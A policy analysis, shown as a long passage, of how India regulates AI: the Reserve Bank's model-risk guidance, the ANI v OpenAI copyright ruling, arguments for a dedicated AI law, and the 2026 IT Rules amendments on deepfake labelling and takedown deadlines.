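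### Finance: the Reserve Bank's guidance

By late 2025 several regulators had begun to adapt their rules to AI, but unevenly. Ravindran and colleagues list a consultation paper on AI from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), ethical guidelines in which the Indian Council of Medical Research asks for bias audits and independent ethics review, and a voluntary fairness standard from the government's telecom engineers. The insurance regulator had cybersecurity guidelines that also affected AI used in underwriting and claims. Most of these measures were voluntary or not written with AI in mind.

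The RBI went further on 3 December 2026, when it issued guidance for banks, other lenders and credit information companies on the risks of models, including AI models, as reported in EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Under the guidance, an institution remains accountable for the results of every model it uses, including any it buys. It should validate a bought model independently, even if the seller provides a certificate. The risk committee of its board should approve any high-risk model, and staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off.

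The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, shows how this works. A bank that wanted to use a vendor's AI model to decide on loans would first record the model in an inventory and rate its risk, based on how much the decisions matter, how hard the model is to understand and how far the bank relies on it without human review. It would then test the model for bias and check how it behaves on unusual inputs. A model that makes important decisions has to meet a higher standard of *explainability*, meaning that the bank can identify the main factors behind a result. If full explanation is impossible, the bank needs compensating controls, such as checking outputs before it acts on them. The bank should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and let them ask for a human.

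The draft also affects vendors, over whom the RBI has no direct authority. Under the draft, a bank's contract with a vendor should give the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the model, and should require the vendor to supply enough technical documentation to validate it. If the vendor will not disclose enough, the bank should restrict its use of the model. A foreign AI company that wants Indian banks as customers therefore has a commercial reason to disclose this information, even if no Indian statute applies to it.

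The RBI's draft guidance is good evidence for the sector approach. It defines a "model" so broadly that it includes a spreadsheet used to set lending rates, so a bank cannot avoid the guidance by claiming that its software is not AI. The RBI could also draw on long experience with credit models, since the draft replaces a chapter of guidance from 2002.

The guidance is weaker evidence that relying on existing law is faster. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) traced the work back to a draft on credit models that it published on 5 August 2024, 28 months before the guidance. The scope grew a great deal, which explains some of that time, but an Act could plausibly have passed in the same period.

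It is also unclear how binding the guidance is. The June draft sets out what institutions "should" do, and yields to the RBI's formal Directions wherever the two conflict. Banks will probably follow it anyway, because the RBI licenses and inspects them and can issue binding directions if they do not. राज (2026), in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, reports that the governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers in August that the bank, not the algorithm, would answer for its decisions. The RBI's pressure on banks depends on their licences. A company that offers a chatbot to the public or sells hiring software has no comparable supervisor, so success in finance does not show that the approach would work for such companies.

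### Copyright: ANI v OpenAI

In copyright, a court has had to apply an old statute to AI without new guidance from Parliament. ANI, a large Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had used its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI's request for an injunction to stop this until the trial.

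According to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, an account of the order by the law firm Intepat, the judge held that storing a text electronically, even briefly, is reproduction, which the Copyright Act, 1957 reserves to the owner. OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's articles at least temporarily during training, so it needed an exception. It relied on section 52(1)(a), which permits *fair dealing* with a work for private or personal use, including research.

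The judge split the exception into a test of purpose and a test of fairness. He reasoned that OpenAI's commercial motive did not disqualify it under the purpose test, because the Act rules out commercial use only in specific clauses. He held that "private" use can include use inside a company, since no member of the public could read or download the stored articles, and that "research" is no longer limited to humans. He found no sign under the fairness test that OpenAI had used the articles for anything except training, no proof that ANI had lost customers, and considerable benefit to the public.

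ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers failed on the evidence. Its examples dated from after the models' training had ended and seemed to come from web pages ChatGPT looked up while answering. They were also not similar enough to ANI's articles to infringe.

Another factor against an injunction was that ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, which suggested that money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. The judge also thought that restraining ChatGPT would harm the growth of AI and of the language models that Indian developers were building, according to PTI's *ANI vs OpenAI* (2026).

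All these findings are provisional, and the judge stated that they would have no bearing on the final outcome. He left several questions open:

- whether the models memorise articles and can repeat them
- whether answers based on web pages that ChatGPT looks up can infringe copyright as a general matter
- whether the exception covers training on pirated or paywalled material
- whether ANI owns the copyright in each of the articles

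The order gives considerable support to the case for relying on existing law. A judge applied a 1957 Act to the training of language models and reached a reasoned answer. The law also proved more flexible than its defenders had supposed. Ravindran and colleagues had doubted that the same exception covered much AI training, because they read it as limited to non-commercial use and closed to institutional research. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, think the order may become a foundation for how Indian courts approach such disputes.

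But that disagreement also shows how hard it was for a developer to know in advance whether training was legal. In November 2025 a government committee thought that much AI training probably fell outside the exception. Eight months later a judge thought that OpenAI's fell inside it, and his view could still be reversed at trial. The case had taken 32 hearings by then, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The judge also had to weigh an industry's growth against publishers' rights, which is the kind of choice legislatures normally make. Parliament could make it by amending the Copyright Act, though, so the case is a better argument for an amendment than for a separate AI law.

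### The objection that guidelines bind no one

Critics object that the government has left the hardest parts of regulating AI to companies and courts. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, described the planned framework as one that "focuses largely on industry self-regulation" and doubted that the guidelines should be called a regulatory document. A company faces no legal penalty for ignoring them. Courts can bind a company, but only after someone sues and only on the facts of that case.

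Ravindran and colleagues concede that voluntary measures lack legal force, but argue that the statutes behind the guidelines remain binding and that the voluntary measures add to them. Competitors and critics can scrutinize a company's published safety tests, and parliamentary committees can question the company. The government also learns which measures work before making any of them compulsory. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025), an opinion piece that called the guidelines "a pragmatic step forward", treated them as a test of whether India needs an AI bill.

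There is also a decent argument for leaving these questions to the courts, which can decide them one case at a time. Justice Bansal could limit his reasoning to articles that anyone could read for free on ANI's website, and leave pirated material for a case that involves it. A legislator writing a general rule has to decide about both at once, with less evidence about either.

These replies depend on someone being able to enforce the law. The committee's own argument was conditional on timely and consistent enforcement, and it acknowledged that India had limited regulatory capacity and no lead regulator for emerging technologies. ANI could pay for 32 hearings, and the RBI has inspectors, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that software made the decision, and so has nothing to take to court. A new Act would not help that applicant much without enforcement either,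 but it could at least require the employer to disclose the tool, as the RBI now expects banks to do with their customers.

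## The case for a dedicated AI law

No Indian authority has the power over chatbot makers that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has over banks. Only Parliament can create such a power, which is the best argument for a dedicated AI law.

The government has not set out its reasons in a single document. Its argument in mid-2026, pieced together from interviews and anonymous briefings, was that the IT Act predates modern AI, that the rules under it apply more readily to platforms than to the companies that build models, and that the state needs legal power to hold those companies to account.

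### The government's argument

The IT Act's age is a weak argument for a new law by itself. Justice Bansal applied a 1957 copyright statute to ChatGPT, and MeitY maintains that the IT Act covers AI because it is technology-neutral. Vaishnaw's complaint is more persuasive if it concerns the kinds of company Parliament had in mind. The people who drafted the Act's provisions on online services in 2000 and 2008 were not thinking of companies whose products generate text themselves.

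MeitY enforces its rules on synthetic content by removing safe harbour from companies that break them, as the government reminded Parliament in July, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Losing safe harbour is a serious threat to a social network, but it means little to a company that sells a model to hospitals or publishes one for anybody to download, because that company hosts nobody's posts and has no safe harbour to lose. MeitY could write a stricter rule, but the penalty for breaking it would be the same. The rules do cover some AI companies, because the February amendments extend to intermediaries whose services let people create synthetic media.

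In June, Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that the government needed a risk framework partly to gain the legal authority to assign responsibility when an AI tool or service broke the rules. This is a better argument for a new law than what an unnamed official told Aryan in April, that AI companies should answer for their products and obey Indian law. Taken literally, that requires no new law, since companies already have to obey the existing ones. CERT-In can currently demand information about a cyber incident, but its powers are limited to cybersecurity. The IT Act does not require developers to test a model for other dangers before releasing it, or let MeitY fine a developer that refuses to share its test results.

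Some officials also worried that a court might strike down the deepfake rules MeitY had already drafted. Raj (2025), in *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act*, quoted unnamed official sources as saying that a full AI law would follow those rules "to avoid possible legal challenges". Legal experts had pointed out that AI rules made under the IT Act could be challenged because the Act does not specifically deal with AI. The story appeared on 3 November 2025, two days before MeitY published guidelines stating that no AI law was needed. MeitY later finalised the deepfake rules without one.

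The legal worry was reasonable, though. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit label online statements about the government's business as false. One reason was that the amendment went beyond the IT Act. If Parliament wrote duties for AI companies into an Act, nobody could challenge those duties on that ground, although a court could still find them unconstitutional.

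Legal powers also need money and staff. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), published in March by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The mission has ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years, of which ₹20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent, is for "Safe & Trusted AI", the part that includes the AI Safety Institute. An Act that required the government to examine models would achieve little on that budget. Vaishnaw repeated in October that a law alone would not be enough, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026).

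### What the law might contain

MeitY has published no outline of the law. The public knows of its contents only through newspaper reports, which rely heavily on unnamed officials.

The common framework that Aryan's sources described in April would set boundaries for AI products and create *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products on a limited number of real users under a regulator's supervision. In June, Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that the law would include a risk framework and that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year. In July, the same edition added that any company starting a new AI-based service in India might have to follow that framework.

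Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* summarised the July reporting in English. The government was comparing the IT Act and the AI Governance Guidelines with the newer risks, to find gaps that a law might need to fill. The subjects under discussion included:

- the liability of companies that develop advanced models
- whether AI companies should have the same safe harbour as social networks
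- synthetic media
- consent for the use of people's data, and ownership of the data that AI systems process

The ministry was still looking for gaps in July and was unlikely to have a bill ready by December, so the timetable reported in June looks optimistic in hindsight.

The risk framework may be the most important item, and it is also the vaguest. It could require a company to assess its own service, record the result and show it to an official on request, or it could require an official's approval before launch. Required approval would in effect be a licence, which Ravindran's committee had advised regulators to avoid unless necessary. Nobody can judge the law's likely burden without knowing which version MeitY has in mind.

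The Indian Express published a more detailed account on 22 July. MeitY was exploring a standalone law, probably separate from the IT Act, according to *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), Ease My Prep's summary for civil-service candidates. The law would mainly require consent for synthetic media, limit AI agents, and provide sandboxes for high-risk uses. MeitY had also asked two private legal experts to draft frameworks for liability, which suggests that it had not settled that question.

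A consent requirement is the clearest addition a dedicated law could make, since the February amendments mostly cover labels and removal. Suppose a company clones an actor's voice for an advertisement without permission and labels the result as synthetic. Even with the label, the actor may have to rely on judge-made rights to stop the advertisement. The data protection Act may not help, because it exempts data that people have made public themselves, which can include the interviews from which the company took the voice. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), another guide for candidates, argues that consent should be revocable and specific to a purpose, so that permission for one advertisement would not cover a political message.

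A consent rule would give some people a veto they should not have. A politician would rarely consent to a satirical video, and a company accused of fraud would not want a documentary to re-enact its board meetings. The rule would need exceptions for satire, journalism and art, and drafters would have to word them carefully because people who make malicious deepfakes would also call their work satire.

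The government was considering how independently AI agents may act and whether they may keep and reuse data after finishing a task. A general limit on "autonomy" would be very hard to enforce because no one has an agreed way to measure it. Anantam IAS more practically suggests regulating what an agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read a calendar poses little danger, even if it runs on a powerful model. One that can move money needs a spending limit, a log of its actions and a human who confirms anything irreversible. A bank regulator could require most of that today, so an Act would matter mainly for agents outside regulated sectors, such as one that manages a company's servers.

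Sandboxes are the weakest reason for a dedicated AI law because regulators already run them without one. MeitY told the Standing Committee that the insurance regulator has had a sandbox since 2019, and the RBI and SEBI, which MeitY reportedly wants to consult, run their own. A company would need a new Act only if its test would otherwise break an existing one.

### What MPs and commentators have asked for

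Nishikant Dubey of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) chairs the Standing Committee, which has 31 seats shared between the two houses. The committee questioned officials at five sittings between January 2025 and January 2026 and presented its report on 30 March 2026. It did not ask for an AI Act in its recommendations on deepfakes and AI governance. On deepfakes, it recorded MeitY's usual view that the IT Act already covers AI, and urged the ministry to bring its draft amendments on synthetic content into force quickly. On governance, it asked to hear about the final version of the sub-committee's report. It also wanted MeitY to speed up a framework for fair access to datasets.

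Citing the committee as a supporter of a dedicated law therefore overstates what these passages recommend. They fit the government's policy of late 2025 better. The committee's request on deepfakes was out of date, because the amendments had taken effect on 20 February, more than a month before the committee adopted its report.

Some individual MPs have gone further. Bharti Pardhi, also of the BJP, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025 in the Lok Sabha, as Thyagarajan reported in *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore*. It would create a statutory framework for ethics and accountability in developing and using AI, and would penalise unauthorised AI surveillance, discriminatory algorithmic decisions and a lack of transparency about how AI reaches decisions. The bill dates from December 2025 and covers AI in sensitive and high-impact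 fields, according to HCAMag's *India proposes comprehensive AI ethics legislation*, which draws on an analysis by the law firm LexOrbis.

Pardhi's bill could close two of the gaps in existing law on hiring software. A duty of transparency would help applicants find out that software had rejected them, and a ban on discriminatory algorithms could cover religion and age. However, the maximum penalty of ₹5 crore (50 million rupees) is a fiftieth of the maximum under the data protection Act and would be negligible for a large AI company.

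The bill is also very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and Parliament last passed one in 1970. MPs mostly use them to draw attention to a subject. Three more, on children's safety online, were on Parliament's agenda in the session that began in July 2026, and IAPP expected none to be taken up. One, by Tewari, would require platforms to anticipate risks to children and design their services to reduce them. It takes the approach that supporters of an AI law want, with duties that apply before anyone is harmed, though it is not an AI bill.

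*The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, went further and urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies. India is a large market, so companies might well adopt an Indian safety standard elsewhere too. But the wish to set an example is a poor guide to what a law should require, and it could tempt the government to pass one before deciding what the law is for.

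### Parliament's scrutiny and the state's power over speech

Another argument for an Act, which Parliament would have to pass, appeals to people who do not trust MeitY with more power. The ministry already governs much of the internet through documents that Parliament does not vote on beforehand. It must lay its rules before both houses, which can jointly change or annul them, but the rules are usually in force by then. It does not have to lay an *advisory*, a letter telling companies what it expects of them, before Parliament at all.

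MeitY has used an advisory to regulate AI before. In March 2024 it told platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. The industry objected, people questioned the ministry's legal authority, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. On 30 March 2026, MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules on intermediaries' compliance with its advisories, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). If a platform could lose its safe harbour for ignoring an advisory, advisories would have much the same force as rules.

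The ministry's dispute with WhatsApp in the summer of 2026 shows how much pressure it can put on a company without a new Act. WhatsApp had announced optional usernames. MeitY feared that criminals would use them for impersonation, gave WhatsApp three days to explain why the feature should not attract action under section 79, and asked it to delay the launch in India, IAPP reported. IAPP later noted that the episode led people to ask whether the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. Although the feature did not involve AI, MeitY could put the same pressure on any AI company that needs safe harbour. An Act could specify when officials may hold back a product, what evidence they need and who hears the appeal.

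This argument depends on Parliament examining the bill properly, and Parliament's record is mixed. The government introduced the data protection bill on 3 August 2023, and both houses had passed it by 9 August without sending it to a committee, though a joint committee had spent two years on an earlier version. An AI Act could also leave the important details to later rules, so that MPs would vote on a framework and MeitY would still write most of the law. The Standing Committee has also asked for rules that were already in force, which gives some reason to doubt that MPs can keep up with the ministry.

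Critics of a new law can also point to the 2008 amendments to the IT Act, which Parliament passed with very little debate. They included section 66A, which made sending a "grossly offensive" message by computer a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Police arrested people for Facebook posts under the section until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2015. MeitY could not have created that offence through the IT Rules, so an Act can do much more damage to free speech than a rule can, and it may take years to undo.

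An AI law could repeat the mistake if it punished synthetic content for being "misleading" or "harmful" without defining either word. Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) lists the grounds on which the state may restrict it, which include public order and defamation but not falsehood. Anantam IAS warns that limits on synthetic media have to stay within those grounds and that vague limits would lead platforms to remove too much. In October, Vaishnaw said of the danger of deepfakes that people "get lured into doing wrong things and believing wrong things", The New Indian Express reported. He was speaking at a launch event, so it would be unfair to treat this as a legal test. But a law against leading people to believe wrong things would give the government far more power than a law against using someone's face without permission.

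These fears are good reasons to keep offences about content out of the law, or to define them very narrowly. They are much weaker reasons to oppose duties to test a model, report an incident or tell applicants that software rejected them. Rejecting an Act would not protect speech from the ministry, which already has blocking powers under section 69A.

### One Act, a frontier law or new chapters in the IT Act

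Parliament could write the same duty into any kind of statute, but in practice the choice affects which companies the drafters consider and which existing provisions they have to work with. The table compares three kinds of statute on four cases, assuming each Act keeps to its natural subject.

| Case | One Act for all AI | Act for frontier models only | New chapters in the IT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
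| Hiring software marks down applicants of one religion | Covered | Missed | Probably missed, since the Act deals with online services and cyber offences |
| Someone makes a deepfake with a small model on a laptop | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| A developer releases a very capable model without testing it | Covered | Covered | Covered only if Parliament adds duties for developers |
| A chatbot company claims safe harbour | Settled only if the Act also amends section 79 | Settled only if the Act also amends section 79 | Settled directly |

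A single Act for all AI would be the broadest option. It could put duties on model developers, companies that build products with the models, and employers or hospitals that use those products. Anantam IAS points out that a broad statute could also "multiply overlap and uncertainty". A bank might have to validate a lending model under the RBI's guidance and then assess it again under the new Act, using a different definition of risk. Parliament could avoid this by letting compliance with an equivalent sector rule count as compliance with the Act, though someone would have to decide which rules are equivalent.

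A new AI authority would take time to set up. Parliament passed the data protection Act in August 2023, but the Act takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to IAPP. On the same schedule, an AI Act passed in 2027 would not be fully in force until about 2031, when the models it was written for would be obsolete. The drafters could reduce the delay by giving the first duties to existing bodies, such as CERT-In.

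An Act limited to frontier models would be much shorter. The American AI company Anthropic proposed such a law to US legislators in October 2026. Its draft would let the government block the release of any model it determined to be at imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Such a law would spare nearly every Indian start-up. It would also raise few questions about speech because it concerns what a model can do rather than what people publish with it.

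A law that covered only frontier models would leave out most of the harms that Indian officials talk about. People can make deepfakes and clone voices with small models, and the danger of an agent depends at least as much on its permissions as on the model behind it. Most of the companies covered would be foreign, and India could keep their models off its own market but not stop their release elsewhere. The definition of "frontier" would also need regular revision, since small models keep gaining abilities that only the largest ones used to have.

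Adding new chapters to the IT Act would be the most direct way to settle who counts as an intermediary. The chapters could also use the Act's existing offences, blocking powers and incident reporting, which courts and companies already know. This would be a smaller task than the general overhaul planned as the Digital India Act, though MPs and companies might still use an amending bill to reopen the debate over safe harbour. MeitY would probably remain the enforcer, a concern for anyone who thinks it already has too much discretion.

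Press reports suggest a broad Act, since the proposals include consent rules for deepfakes and sandboxes for banks, which don't belong in a law on frontier models. The Indian Express reported that the Act would probably be separate from the IT Act. Such a broad law fits rather badly with the government's best argument, which is that it has little control over the companies that build models. Parliament could fix that with a short Act on testing, disclosure and penalties. A risk framework for every new AI service would go much further, and Indian companies that build applications on other people's models would have to do much of the extra work.

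## Have the IT rules worked against deepfakes?

Krishnan said on 3 July that India's rules had been adequate for the first problems AI raised, and deepfakes were his main example. The claim is fair if he meant that MeitY had filled a gap in the law. In February 2026 the ministry amended the IT Rules to define deepfakes, require labels on synthetic media and cut the time for removing unlawful material from 36 hours to three. It is much less certain that Indians now come across fewer harmful deepfakes. The amendment had been in force for only 19 weeks when Krishnan spoke, and the takedown figures and court cases of 2026 mostly measure things other than how often people see harmful deepfakes.

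### What counts as synthetic

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) added the term *synthetically generated information* to the IT Rules. Material has to meet three tests:

- It is audio, an image or video.
- Someone has used a computer to create or alter it so that it appears real.
- It shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable" from the real thing.

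A convincing clone of the prime minister's voice meets all three tests, but a cartoon of him fails the last one. Freshfields points out that text never counts. In August, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that synthetic text was among the threats from deepfakes, according to ProKerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). But an AI-written article full of invented quotations needs no label under the amendment. A platform has to remove it only if it breaks another law and a court or authority orders its removal.

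The definition also leaves out three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change what the original shows or means
- routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including with invented examples, if nobody ends up with a false document
- improvements to accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability that leave every material part of the original alone

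The ministry repeated in an FAQ on 11 February that AI-assisted editing does not by itself make something synthetic (India TV, 2026). These exclusions are sensible, because almost every phone now alters the photographs it takes. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a broadcaster dubbing a minister's Hindi speech into Tamil with a clone of his voice and redrawing his lips to match. This is translation, but the voice and lips are arguably material parts of the original, so a cautious broadcaster would label the result.

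### Labels, hidden data and declarations

The broadest duties require any intermediary whose service people can use to make or share synthetic media, such as an image generator or a video app, to take reasonable technical measures to stop users making or sharing unlawful synthetic material. The amendment lists several kinds, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent, false documents, material about obtaining explosives or weapons, and false portrayals of a real person or event that are "likely to deceive". This last category covers most of what people call malicious deepfakes.

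All other synthetic material needs a label that viewers can easily notice, and audio needs a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata (data stored in the file that viewers do not normally see) with a unique identifier for the service that made it. This does not identify the user, but the service must warn users that, in accordance with the law, it may tell the victim of an unlawful deepfake who made it.

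An October 2025 draft of the rules would have required the label to cover at least 10 per cent of the picture. MeitY instead required the label to be prominent, which suits different screens and formats better but leaves platforms less sure what counts as prominent.

The rules call for blocking deceptive synthetic media and labelling the rest, but whether a clip deceives anyone can depend on its label. Suppose a comedian publishes a realistic video of a minister singing. A large label would make it plainly a joke, but some viewers would believe it without one. The same clip might therefore be lawful with the label and prohibited without it, and the amendment gives no guidance on this.

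Social networks with more than five million registered users in India, called *significant social media intermediaries*, have a further duty. Before publishing any content, they must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if either the user or the check confirms that it is.

The rules are unclear about how strict this duty is. An explanatory note limits it to "reasonable and proportionate" checks, but then adds that the platform must ensure that no synthetic material goes out without a declaration or label, which no detector can guarantee. Another clause treats a platform as having failed in its duty if it *knowingly* permitted, promoted or failed to act on synthetic material that broke the rules. A court would probably excuse a platform that used a decent detector and unknowingly missed something, but the platform's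 lawyers cannot be sure of that.

### The deadlines, and one video followed through a day

The amendment cut four deadlines. *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, on the government portal Vikaspedia, lists what each one applies to.

| What the platform receives | Before | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
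| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The shortest deadline applies to complaints that don't have to go through an official or judge. This helps victims, since few people can get a court order quickly.

In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a fake video to a large platform at 9 am on a Monday and declares it genuine. The video shows a state's finance minister recommending a fraudulent investment scheme.

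| Time | Event | What the platform risks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | The platform's detector misses the fake, and the video goes up without a label | Little, if its checks were reasonable and it did not know |
| 11 am | The minister's office complains of impersonation | A breach of its duties if the video is still up at 1 pm (under the old rules, 11 am on Tuesday) |
| 2 pm | The video is still up, and an authorised police officer sends a written notice | Loss of safe harbour if it has not acted by 5 pm (under the old rules, 2 am on Wednesday) |
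| 5 pm, video removed | The platform has met the second deadline but missed the first | An argument over whether the missed complaint cost it safe harbour |
| 5 pm, video left up | The platform has missed both deadlines | Lawsuits from the minister and from people who lost money, and possibly a criminal case |

The platform could still win those cases, since losing safe harbour only removes a defence, but Freshfields notes that fines and criminal liability may follow.

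The new deadline for the police notice would bring this video down within eight hours of its upload. Under the old one it could have stayed up for 41. Officials gave this as their reason for the change, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*: 36 hours was not enough once content had gone viral. They are surely right about that. A fraudulent video does most of its damage on the first day, and a takedown on Wednesday would not return anyone's money. (Singh's article, from August, describes the changes as proposals, but they had by then been in force for over five months.)

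A platform risks almost nothing by removing a lawful video. Suppose a police officer wrongly judges a parody to be unlawful and the platform takes it down. The amendment confirms that removals made to comply with the rules do not endanger safe harbour. The user can complain and appeal, but the platform faces no penalty for the mistake. Since leaving up an unlawful video may bring lawsuits, a prudent company will remove doubtful material.

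### Whether labels can work

People who make malicious deepfakes are the least likely to label them. The amendment bars intermediaries from letting users remove a label or its metadata, but a user can crop the picture, record the screen or convert the file with other software. Someone who runs an open model on a laptop need not add a label at all. The labelling duties will work best on honest users, which has some value because realistic but harmless clips also mislead people when others share them without context.

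For everyone else, the system depends on the platforms' detectors, which can flag more genuine videos than synthetic ones when synthetic videos are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that users upload a million videos, of which 10,000 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the synthetic videos and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones would flag 9,000 synthetic videos and 19,800 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of its labels would be wrong. A platform could set its detector to flag fewer videos, but it would then miss more fakes. Wrong labels could also help a politician who was filmed taking a bribe to dismiss the video as fake.

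Prasada told Parliament in July and August that clear labels and traceable metadata would let users identify synthetic material. That describes the rule's purpose but isn't evidence that platforms comply. The amendment doesn't require platforms to publish how many uploads they label or how often their detectors are wrong. An outside group could test labelling fairly cheaply by uploading a few hundred synthetic clips from Indian accounts, half with their metadata intact and half without, and counting how many get a label. Figures of that kind are needed to judge whether the labelling rules are "adequate".

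### The proposal for a label that stays on screen

On 21 April, two months after the amendment took effect, MeitY published a draft that would tighten it. The label would have to stay visible "throughout the duration of the content" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. According to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), the change would probably matter most for short-video platforms, broadcasters that use AI-generated pictures and political advertisers.

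The proposal would fix a weakness of labels shown only at the start of a video, because anyone can trim the first three seconds off a clip and many viewers join halfway through. A label that stays in the frame throughout would be harder to crop out, though a small one in a corner would still be easy to remove. The change would not help with audio, because the draft alters only the words about visual display. A cloned voice would still need a disclosure only at the start, where it is easiest to cut, and a forwarded voice message has no picture to carry a warning. The change would also do nothing about deepfakes that never had a label.

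MeitY added the idea to draft amendments it had published on 30 March, and extended the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May to give people time to study it. Companies had already asked for more time and clearer drafting, Krishnan said after meeting them, according to Outlook Business' *Stakeholders Flag Clarity Concerns Over New IT Rules; Govt Assures Flexibility*.

The label rule still appears to be a proposal in early December. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might separately bring into force another part of the package, which would oblige intermediaries to follow its advisories. This suggests that MeitY had split the package and put the advisories first. If so, it weakens the usual argument that rules are much faster than Acts, since seven months after the deadline for comments MeitY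 had apparently not finished changing one phrase about displaying labels.

### The Gadkari videos

The best-documented test of the takedown rules came a month after Krishnan's remarks. Nitin Gadkari, the Union roads minister, wanted platforms to remove AI-generated videos and other posts claiming that he and his family had profited from E20, the government's policy of blending petrol with 20 per cent ethanol. By 27 July the Bombay High Court had allowed him to sue Meta, Google, X and others, according to the OECD's *Bombay High Court Allows Nitin Gadkari to Sue Over AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents.

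On 5 August Justice Arif Doctor ordered the platforms to take down everything Gadkari had identified in his suit. The judge found the material defamatory on its face, the legal news site LiveLaw reported. He also ordered the platforms to disclose who had uploaded it, according to Open's *Bombay HC Orders Meta, X to Remove Alleged Deepfake Posts*. Gadkari could report any similar material that appeared later directly to the platforms, which would have to act swiftly, News Arena (2026) reported. The order was provisional, and the companies had four weeks to file their replies.

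The case was back in court on 2 September. LiveLaw reported that Justice Doctor noted a problem with some of the material, particularly on X, despite his clear order of 5 August. He repeated the order and extended it to posts that Gadkari had since found.

This is poor evidence that the rules were adequate. The three-hour deadline starts only when a platform receives an order, so it could not shorten Gadkari's wait of at least nine days between getting permission to sue and getting the order. Four weeks after the order, he had to return to court. A Union minister with good lawyers is also about as well placed as any victim in India to seek an order. The judge seems to have seen the difficulty, since he stressed that platforms needed quicker ways to remove abusive content, according to Telangana Today's *Bombay High Court orders Meta, X and Google to remove posts* (2026).

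Court records make the rules look worse than they are, though nobody can tell how much worse without figures on complaints and how quickly platforms act on them. Cases reach a court when faster methods have failed or when the victim wants more than removal, as Gadkari did when he sought the uploaders' names. If a platform removes a fake within two hours of a complaint, a victim who wants only removal has no reason to sue, so the success doesn't appear in those records.

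The February amendment requires large platforms to use technical measures to detect re-uploads, whereas previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so. But the duty covers only content identical to something the platform has already removed after an order or notice. It doesn't cover a video with a new voice-over or a slightly different version generated with AI. Justice Doctor's instruction about similar material went further than the rules do, but it protects only Gadkari.

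Courts have also set deadlines much longer than three hours. On 16 March, less than a month after the three-hour deadline took effect, the Bombay High Court gave online shops and AI platforms eight days to remove deepfakes and other unauthorised uses of the actor Shilpa Shetty's identity (Mahajani, 2026, *Bombay HC Orders E-Commerce, AI Platforms To Remove Deepfake Content*). Eight days may be fair for a shop that has to search its listings for unauthorised merchandise, but it is a very long time to leave a fake video on a social network.

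### What the takedown figures measure

Platforms are removing much more content. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, about 194 times the 28,000 it restricted in the same months of 2025.

The number covers restricted content in general and includes seven weeks before the three-hour deadline took effect, so it cannot show that the rules worked against deepfakes. An increase this large probably reflects changes in how officials send notices or how Meta counts restrictions at least as much as changes in what people post. A count of removals would also rise whether platforms were catching more fakes or deleting more lawful posts, so it is equally consistent with the government's account and its critics'.

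Meta restricted about 30,000 items a day. Spending five minutes on each would take roughly 310 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Meta could easily afford that, so the volume alone does not make careful review impossible for it. Careful review would be harder for a small platform, which needs staff on duty at night and on holidays even if notices seldom arrive.

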